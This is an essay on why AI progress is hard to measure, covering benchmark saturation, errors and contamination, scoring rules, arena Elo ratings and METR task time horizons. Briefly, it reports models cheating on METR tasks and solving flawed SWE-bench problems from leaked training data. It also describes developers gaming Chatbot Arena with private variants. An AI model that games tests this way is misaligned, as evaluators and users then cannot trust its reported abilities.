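MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from nearly useless to useful and back to nearly useless in a few years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%. Since 2024, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, so close together that the differences could be noise. The benchmark is now saturated, and companies have stopped reporting their scores on it.

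The six models in OpenAI's comparison now score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is 0.7 percentage points behind Astra on that benchmark, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, it scores 19.1% and Astra scores 57.9%.

The size of a step between two models therefore depends heavily on the test. OpenAI reports these scores for Astra and its predecessor:

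| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (hardest problems) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 |

Saturation explains the small gain on GPQA Diamond but not the even smaller gain on LifeSciBench, where both models have plenty of room to improve.

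Because scores have a floor and a ceiling, steady progress can also look uneven on a single benchmark. Suppose that a model's odds of solving a typical problem, $S/(1-S)$, grow tenfold every year. Starting from odds of 1 to 100, the yearly scores are 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. The gains are 8, 41, 41 and 8 points, so progress seems to start slowly, speed up and then stall, although the odds grew at a constant rate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives this as one reason for having underestimated the pace of progress. Todd had not fully appreciated that, on such an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%.

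FrontierMath scores can support either a steady trend or a sharp acceleration, depending on the scale and the starting score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a starting score for 2025 of 2.0%, or 24% after OpenAI's o3, and a final score of 40.7%. By September 2026, according to Todd, the best score was 94%. From the 2.0% baseline, progress was nearly twice as fast in 2026 as in 2025 when measured in points per month, but only about a fifth faster when measured by growth in the odds of a correct answer. From o3's 24%, progress sped up by a factor of four or five on either scale.

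FrontierMath can no longer separate the best models well, while the hardest mathematics test is too difficult to separate most of the models tested on it. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 conjectures from the collection of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all of them open as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof, on a budget of \$300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four models scored 0%, so the test can't rank those four.

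The First Proof project (2026) tested AI systems on ten research problems of intermediate difficulty, which mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages. Astra answered seven correctly. So one model scores 98%, 70% or 3% in mathematics, depending on which problems the testers choose. Tracking progress over decades would require combining many such tests, but their percentages do not show how to combine them. Lee points out that Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than MMLU, but that it is difficult to say how much harder. Composite indices are meant to solve this problem.

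### Faulty and leaked questions

Many benchmarks have a real ceiling below 100%. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so an honest model can't score much above 93%.

Mathematicians who re-reviewed a random subsample of FrontierMath for Epoch AI originally found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of June 2026 changed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set.

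These repairs make the steep rise in FrontierMath scores harder to interpret. If a third of the answer keys were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67% on the old version. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* gives an earlier record of 50%, by GPT-5.4 Pro, and reports that FrontierMath's makers then expected saturation in a year or two. That model may have been much closer to the ceiling than anyone knew. Some of the later rise to 94% probably came from fixing the test, but most of it shouldn't be attributed to the fix, because a model still has to solve nearly every problem to score 94%.

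Errors in a benchmark tend to be discovered late because they cause a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose 10% of the questions are impossible to get right as marked. A model that scores 40% fails 60 questions out of 100, and flawed questions account for only a sixth of those failures. A model that scores 85% fails 15, and flawed questions account for two thirds of them. So errors that hardly mattered when comparing early models can dominate comparisons of later ones.

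OpenAI found this in SWE-bench Verified, which it had created in August 2024 by having experts filter an older benchmark, with three reviewing each problem. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test, OpenAI audited the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one.

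The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems it covered. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name missing from the problem description, so many correct solutions fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

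OpenAI picked these problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the test "Flawed". If no model could solve those 82 problems legitimately, the maximum score would be about 84%, only three points above the record.

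Some models solved problems despite these flaws, which was suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly state, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. This is contamination, meaning that a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers.

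To look for further signs that models had seen the benchmark in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training, stopped reporting scores, and recommended that other developers do the same.

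*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes saturation both to more competent models and to the likely presence of many test sets in training data. A rising score alone does not distinguish between the two. Keeping problems private helps keep them out of training data, and Epoch AI does this for all but 12 of FrontierMath's problems. But it also prevents outsiders from finding errors in those problems, and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it.

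### What the questions measure

Even a benchmark with no errors or leaks may not measure what its name suggests. In the largest recent review of this question, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

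Questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. The review is itself limited because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, and because the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which may include some of the most important ones for frontier models.

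Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are supposed to. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight of the benchmarks as saturated or unreliable. A reasoning test and a knowledge test often ranked the models as similarly as two tests of the same kind did, although they should agree less if they measure separate abilities. Scoring method predicted the agreement between two benchmarks better than the concept they were supposed to measure did. One popular test of social bias ranked the models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias.

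This agreement between the rankings makes it harder to treat one chart as a measure of "reasoning" and another as a measure of "knowledge." It gives some support to the idea of a single measure of capability, since one general ability might explain why the rankings agree. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for such an ability.

A score also depends on the scaffold. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the test's makers, who give 63% for the same model without a new adapter. OpenAI says its setup changes two settings to match real use better and does not target the test. That is a fair reason to report the higher figure, but a chart that mixed the two setups would show about 37 points of progress with no change in the model.

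### Scoring rules and "emergent" abilities

Suppose that a task needs 20 correct steps and that a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability $p^{20}$. A tester who gives credit for each step and a tester who requires a perfect result would report very different scores:

| Score with credit for each step ($p$) | Score for perfect results only ($p^{20}$) |
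|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

As the success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, the all-or-nothing score rises from 12% to 82%. An improvement of about the same size per step, from 80% to 90%, raises that score far less.

This arithmetic was central to a dispute about whether large models suddenly acquire new abilities. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. On many tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. If abilities really appear this way, developers can't predict them by testing smaller models.

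In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. GPT-3 models had seemed to improve suddenly on arithmetic problems, but the improvement became smooth when they counted the wrong symbols in each answer instead of requiring a perfect answer. In a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that gave no partial credit.

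Wei replied that people want an exact answer for many tasks. A sum with one wrong digit is of little use to the person who asked for it. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues raised a different objection. They plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size and found that performance on some tasks was no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scoring rules. In 2025, Bean and colleagues still listed emergent abilities among the contested interpretations of test results.

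Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a sharp rise in a score is weak evidence of a sharp change inside the model. But a user who needs all 20 steps to be correct still experiences a sharp change, so the all-or-nothing score is the better measure for them. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and permanent, so a model that notices and corrects its own mistakes would do better than $p^{20}$.

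Scoring rules can change how models rank. First Proof introduced negative marks in its latest round so that systems would give no answer rather than a wrong one. Suppose one system answers seven questions correctly and three wrongly, while another answers six correctly and leaves four blank. The first wins 7 to 6 under ordinary marking. If each wrong answer subtracts a point, the second wins 6 to 4. Which system is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

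### What scores can support

Despite these problems, benchmarks are fairly good at ranking models that are far apart in capability. Most capability benchmarks produce similar rankings, so a model that is well ahead on one is usually ahead on others. Rankings of close rivals are less reliable. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering.

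Benchmark scores show the order of models more reliably than the size of the gaps between them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind on general benchmarks. In October, First Proof found major errors in every solution from a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3. Its reviewers judged the system generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025, ten months earlier.

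Benchmarks are also cheap and often public. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on Nvidia's H200 chips for their study, among other costs, and published the results for others to use. Harder tests cost more. FrontierMath Erdős can cost up to \$300 per problem, or about \$20,000 per model, and First Proof gathered 30 experts for two days to grade its solutions.

Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* defends benchmarks against the charge that saturation makes them pointless, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests how to build new ones. Classic reasoning benchmarks used text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that a human expert could do in a few hours. Dropping any one of these conditions allows harder tests. For example, Epoch AI staff gave models the manual for a piece of IKEA furniture and a photograph of its parts, and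 asked in which step each part first appeared. The best models scored around 40%.

Some of the new tests have no ceiling at 100%. AlgoTune measures how much faster AI systems can make numerical programs run. Speed is on a ratio scale, so this is one of the few benchmarks where twice the score means twice as much of what people want. But that holds only for numerical programs, and a fourfold speed-up doesn't necessarily take twice the ability of a twofold one.

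A percentage can also have a clear meaning if the test is close to a real job. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them into the project. This standard avoids a fault of SWE-bench Verified, which can fail a good fix because a function has an unexpected name. If the share of acceptable changes rises from 30% to 60%, maintainers can expect to accept twice as many of the model's changes on similar work, so the ratio between the two scores describes something they value.

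A model whose acceptance rate doubles is not necessarily twice as good at software engineering. The rate does not measure how large the accepted changes were, how much time they saved, or whether the model could plan a new project. It also cannot exceed 100%. If it reached that point, Cognition would need to test the model on harder work, where a 60% acceptance rate would mean something different from 60% on the old work.

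The score also depends on the instructions given to the model. On version 1.1 of FrontierCode's main set, OpenAI reports 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 53.5% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI ran Astra with an added instruction to follow each project's conventions and avoid unnecessary files. A customer who omits that instruction may see fewer of the model's changes accepted.

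## Elo ratings and other head-to-head comparisons

Head-to-head comparisons avoid the ceiling on benchmark scores because a model's rivals improve along with it. Testers only have to find out which of two models did better, and they can then use statistics to turn the results into ratings. These ratings come closer than any other score for AI models to putting ability itself on a ratio scale.

### From wins to ratings

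The physicist Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess players. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the system predicts

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is $10^{-0.25} \approx 0.56$, so A should win $1/1.56$, or 64%, of the time. A lead of 400 points gives $1/1.1$, or 91%, which is odds of 10 to 1. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction. Elo ratings therefore have no true zero, and a player rated 2,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,000.

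The Bradley–Terry model, which is older, instead gives each player a strength $\pi$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

The odds that A wins are then $\pi_A/\pi_B$. The two formulas are the same if $\pi = 10^{R/400}$, but strength, unlike an Elo rating, has a true zero. A player with zero strength would lose to everyone, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. Doubling strength adds $400\log_{10}2$, or about 120, Elo points.

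This scale also produces testable predictions. If A's odds against B are 2 to 1 and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, A's odds against C should be 6 to 1, even if A and C have never been compared directly. Composite indices use a similar equation, with a benchmark in place of the opponent.

### How an arena works

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, applies this method to people's preferences. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

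The operators first used Elo's method, which adjusts the ratings after every battle. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) explains that this made the ratings noisy because they depended heavily on the order of the battles. The operators now fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once and convert the estimated strengths to the Elo scale.

Arenas have advantages over benchmarks because visitors keep bringing new questions and nobody needs an answer key. But people vote for the answer they prefer, and they can prefer it for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

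### Style

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. They estimated how features of an answer were related to winning, after controlling for which model wrote it. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. The same difference in length raised the odds by 8%, and in variety of vocabulary by 17%. Under the Elo formula, these increases correspond to about 18, 14 and 27 points, respectively.

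When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ratings for all the features they measured, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places.

The style-adjusted ranking is not obviously better, since a longer answer may be more complete and formatting can make an answer easier to use. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured capability better, so they recommend publishing both. Chatbot Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

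### Private testing and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million Chatbot Arena battles and found that some developers tested many private variants of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores favours lucky ones. Suppose a developer enters 50 identical copies of a model, and each receives 3,000 votes against evenly matched rivals. Each rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest copy should score about 14 points too high. LMArena, which runs the arena, estimates the gain at about 11 points for the same numbers of tests and votes in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, and notes that it fades as new votes arrive.

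Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, of about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 from 10 in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants would differ. This objection seems right, since the expected gain is proportional to the assumed spread.

Real variants do differ, though. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of one model that had both done well in internal tests. The two scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Two identical copies of a smaller model scored 1069 and 1052. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so neither gap is strong evidence by itself. But a real difference between variants would remain if new votes were collected.

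LMArena says it is good if the arena helps developers find their best model, and that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows. This defence works only if the public gets the model that earned the score. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place with a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one users had.

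Developers also learn from the prompts visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%. This data is useful partly because prompts recur, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 appearing again word for word the next month.

To test how much arena data could help, researchers trained three copies of a model on different proportions of it and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 arena prompts. The copy trained without arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons with a fixed rival, and the copy trained on 70% arena data won 49.9%. This is a gain of about 200 Elo points, but the MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

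LMArena replies that an AI judge graded these answers, so the result does not show a gain of that size among human voters. But ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the arena's, so some gain in the arena is likely.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that even impartially run arenas are vulnerable to manipulation, partly because a model's Bradley–Terry rank can depend on which other models are in the pool.

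### A rating belongs to a pool

The Bradley–Terry model gives each player one strength, so it cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. For example, three equally large groups of voters might rank three AI models in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the fitted ratings are all equal and predict that each model has a 50% chance of winning any battle.

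Milder departures from the rating model can make the gap between two AI models depend on a third. Suppose A and B each win half their battles against each other, which gives them equal ratings. Model C then joins the arena and loses to A 80% of the time and to B 60% of the time, with each pair meeting equally often. The fitted ratings now put A about 49 points ahead of B, although voters still split evenly between them. If C had instead done better against A than against B, B would be ahead.

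The zero point of the rating scale also moves. Compar:IA sets the average rating at 1,000, so an unchanged model's rating falls when better models join the pool. Anyone who plots ratings over many years has to keep some old models in the pool as a reference.

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had retired 205 of 243 public models without notice. The share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% to 43.5% between April 2023 and January 2025, so old and new models earned their ratings on different questions. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking.

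*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence that comparisons can nonetheless stay stable. It analyzes 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters became harder to satisfy, and for the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But when voters did choose a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

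Comparisons also showed progress that the absolute verdicts did not. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score 78% against an average one from May 2023, a gain of about 220 Elo points in 15 months. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole arena rose slightly over the same period, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

How large such a gain looks depends on what people ask. Suppose the better of two models wins 90% of votes on hard prompts, while on easy prompts both answer well and voters split evenly:

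| Share of hard prompts | Better model's share of votes | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 28 |
| 50% | 70% | 147 |
| 100% | 90% | 382 |

Strong models can therefore bunch together on a leaderboard because most visitors ask questions that all of them can answer.

### Chess engines

Chess should suit these ratings better than chatbots do, since its rules are fixed and voters don't decide the result. But at the highest level, chess games, like easy prompts, often fail to show which competitor is stronger. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) notes that many people suspect chess is a draw with perfect play. The developers of Stockfish, the leading chess engine, report that top engines of similar strength draw nearly all their games from the normal starting position.

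One example is a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. If a draw counts as half a win, the winner scores 58.5%, which is a lead of about 60 Elo points. If draws don't count, the winner's odds are 19 to 2, a lead of about 390 points.

To get more decisive games, testers start from openings that favour one side and let each engine play both sides. Kaufman's *Stockfish 16 vs Stockfish 15.1* (2023) reports thousand-game matches in which Stockfish 16 led by 45 points with unbalanced openings and 11.5 with standard ones. The lead also depends on how games are counted. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a newer version leads Stockfish 15 by 131 points over 500 games when each game counts separately, and by 307 when each pair of games from the same opening counts as one contest.

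Longer thinking time can shrink rating gaps. In the Computer Chess Index (2026) ratings, Stockfish gained 227 points between versions 12 and 18 in games that start with 8 seconds on the clock, but only 135 in games that start with 2 minutes and 24 seconds.

Kaufman, who helped develop the rival engine Komodo, discussed this in a 2022 forum thread, *Testing depend largely on good Openings*. He doubted that any engine would ever reach 3,600 on one well-known rating list with normal openings, where the top engine was then rated 3,540. With unbalanced openings, he saw no obvious limit and mentioned 5,000 or 6,000. He conceded that critics could reasonably say such games are not real chess.

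Chess engines can keep improving after match results stop showing it. Kominek's *Chess is a draw* estimates how many positions different versions of Stockfish must examine per move to avoid losing from the normal starting position. Stockfish 12 needed at least 128 million, and Stockfish 15.1 needed at least 8 million. These are provisional lower bounds from fairly few games, but they suggest a large gain in efficiency. A match between the two versions wouldn't show that gain if both had enough time, because the games would be draws.

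Engines are also too strong to place on the human scale. Stockfish would need to draw or lose at least a handful of games against a person to get a meaningful human rating. If one side wins every game, no finite rating gap fits the results best, because a larger gap always fits better.

### Winning more often and being better

Suppose a model beats a rival in 99.9% of coding contests. Its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, so its Bradley–Terry strength is about 1,000 times its rival's. But it may be far less than 1,000 times better at coding.

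Imagine contests in which the model that solves more problems wins. Model A solves 60% of problems and model B solves 50%, independently of each other. With ties counted as half a win, A's advantage depends on the length of the contest:

| Problems per contest | A's score | Ratio of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 92% | 12 |
| 470 | 99.9% | about 1,000 |

Luck matters less in a longer contest, so the slightly better model wins more reliably. All three ratios correctly describe how often A wins. But a company that gave both models the same large set of similar problems would get 20% more solutions from A, however often A had beaten B.

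A defender of these ratings could fix the length and rules of the contest. The ratio would then keep one meaning, but it would still describe only the odds in that contest. How well those odds reflect coding ability in general is a question of construct validity. Most useful work also has no opponent. A patient, for example, wants a correct diagnosis and gains nothing extra if the program that made it beat another program by a wide margin.

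Elo ratings work well when winning is the whole aim. A chess engine exists largely to win games, and Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by playing tens of thousands of games and estimating the difference in Elo. They need to know whether the new version wins more often under their conditions, and the Elo difference measures this. A company can use votes in the same way to choose between two versions of a chatbot, provided that its own users cast them and that it cares about which answers they prefer.

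## Task time horizons

A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Unlike an Elo rating, it has meaning outside a pool of competitors. It does not measure how long the model itself works. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

### From timed people to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the first version of the method. METR assembled 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, such as a nine-minute task to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The other seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each.

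METR then recruited professionals with about five years of experience on average and timed more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, its length is $(40 \times 60 \times 90)^{1/3} = 60$ minutes. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no timings.

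Next, METR ran each model about eight times on every task and marked each run as a success or a failure. For each model it fitted a curve that relates the probability of success $p$ to the length of the task $t$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

This is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human completion time. The predicted probability of success is 50% when $t = h$, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The other parameter, $\beta$, determines how sharply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

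Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 and 1/4, so making the task 16 times as long divides the odds by 16, and $\beta = 1$. The odds are even at 60 minutes, which is the model's 50% horizon. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 99% horizon of 36 seconds. Real results do not lie exactly on such a curve, so METR fits it to all the tasks at once. In METR's data, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons.

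The metric's range made it attractive. GPT-2 has a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 has one of 110 minutes, 3,300 times as long. Most benchmarks can't be used to compare models that differ so much. Minutes also have a true zero, so a doubling time makes sense, and most people can picture a two-hour job more easily than ten points on an index. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

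### How the trend changed

The first paper estimated the doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because the old descriptions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or models could easily cheat.

| Estimate | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
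|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Version 1.1, with older results for the first three models | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Version 1.1 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Version 1.1 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

These estimates differ partly because they cover different periods, and researchers dispute whether progress sped up in 2024. The choice of tasks also affects them. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as the original GPT-4's on the old tasks (138 minutes versus 5.4 minutes) and 61 times as long on the new ones (214 minutes versus 3.5 minutes), although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different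 distribution of difficulty.

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update in November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons still double roughly every 3.6 months.

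Models did worse where the work required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results are not surprising, because developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer. But they mean that a time horizon of a work week is a poor guide to whether a laboratory could let a model choose its next research project.

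### Running out of long tasks

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR's set has few very long tasks, that researchers more often had to guess their lengths, and that the best models now solve most of the set. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. A handful of tasks is not enough to compare models reliably. For example, if two models had $\beta = 1$ and horizons of 12 and 24 hours, they would succeed on 43% and 60% of 16-hour tasks. With 15 such tasks, the better model would lead by fewer than three successes on average, and a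 slightly different choice of tasks could easily produce or hide that lead.

In May 2026, METR added the next large step, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated time horizon of "at least" 16 hours. It also issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours. A lower bound like this does little to help forecasters judge whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

Longer tasks raise the limit on the horizons researchers can measure, but timing people on them is expensive. If five professionals each spent a 40-hour week on each of 20 tasks, the work would take 4,000 hours, considerably more than METR's whole first study. If researchers estimate the task lengths instead, the measured horizon depends more on their guesses.

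Errors in human times affect the trend less than they affect individual models' horizons. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

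An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. METR may have had stronger professionals attempt the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. If a task of true length $t$ had a measured length proportional to $t^{0.9}$, a true horizon of $h$ would have a measured value proportional to $h^{0.9}$, and the measured doubling time would be 11% too long. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the necessary data.

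Even people who know the metric well have found its growth hard to predict. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of about 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, and about a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached half the median forecast. In November, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was a work week, or about 40 hours.

### Hours and ability

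METR's formula assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve $f$ that all 26 models share:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$. They fitted the equation to some of the tasks and predicted the results on the others. The flexible curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures, mainly because it improved the estimates for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. In that range, difficulty hardly rises with human time. METR's chart shows almost two doublings between a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon, but they have similar chances of success on tasks of every length.

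Human time is still a good overall guide to difficulty on METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found a strong relation between the two across the full set, but a line that fits well from one second to 30 hours can still be badly wrong between 2 and 30 minutes. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses the relation in reverse, estimating task difficulty from AI models' results and then predicting how long people would need, without a new human study for each benchmark.

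Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$ without converting them to human time. After they matched the scale to METR's, these abilities agreed almost perfectly with METR's published horizons ($R^2 = 0.996$), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's logarithmic chart may therefore be a good chart of ability at METR's tasks, and the use of minutes on its axis may be incidental.

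But is the ability growing exponentially, or only the minutes? Gregory Lewis, one of the critics whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argues that the exponential may come from the way people's completion times grow with difficulty. Suppose that a person of ability $a$ needs a time

$$t = t_0\,e^{k(d-a)}$$

for a task of difficulty $d$. An equal step in difficulty then always multiplies the time by the same factor. If AI models improve steadily, so that the difficulty they can handle rises by the same amount every year, their horizons will grow exponentially. Lewis points to research on human test-takers, whose completion times are usually well described by models of this kind. A crossword fan may need five minutes for an easy puzzle and three hours for a very hard one, but few people would conclude that solving the second takes 36 times the ability.

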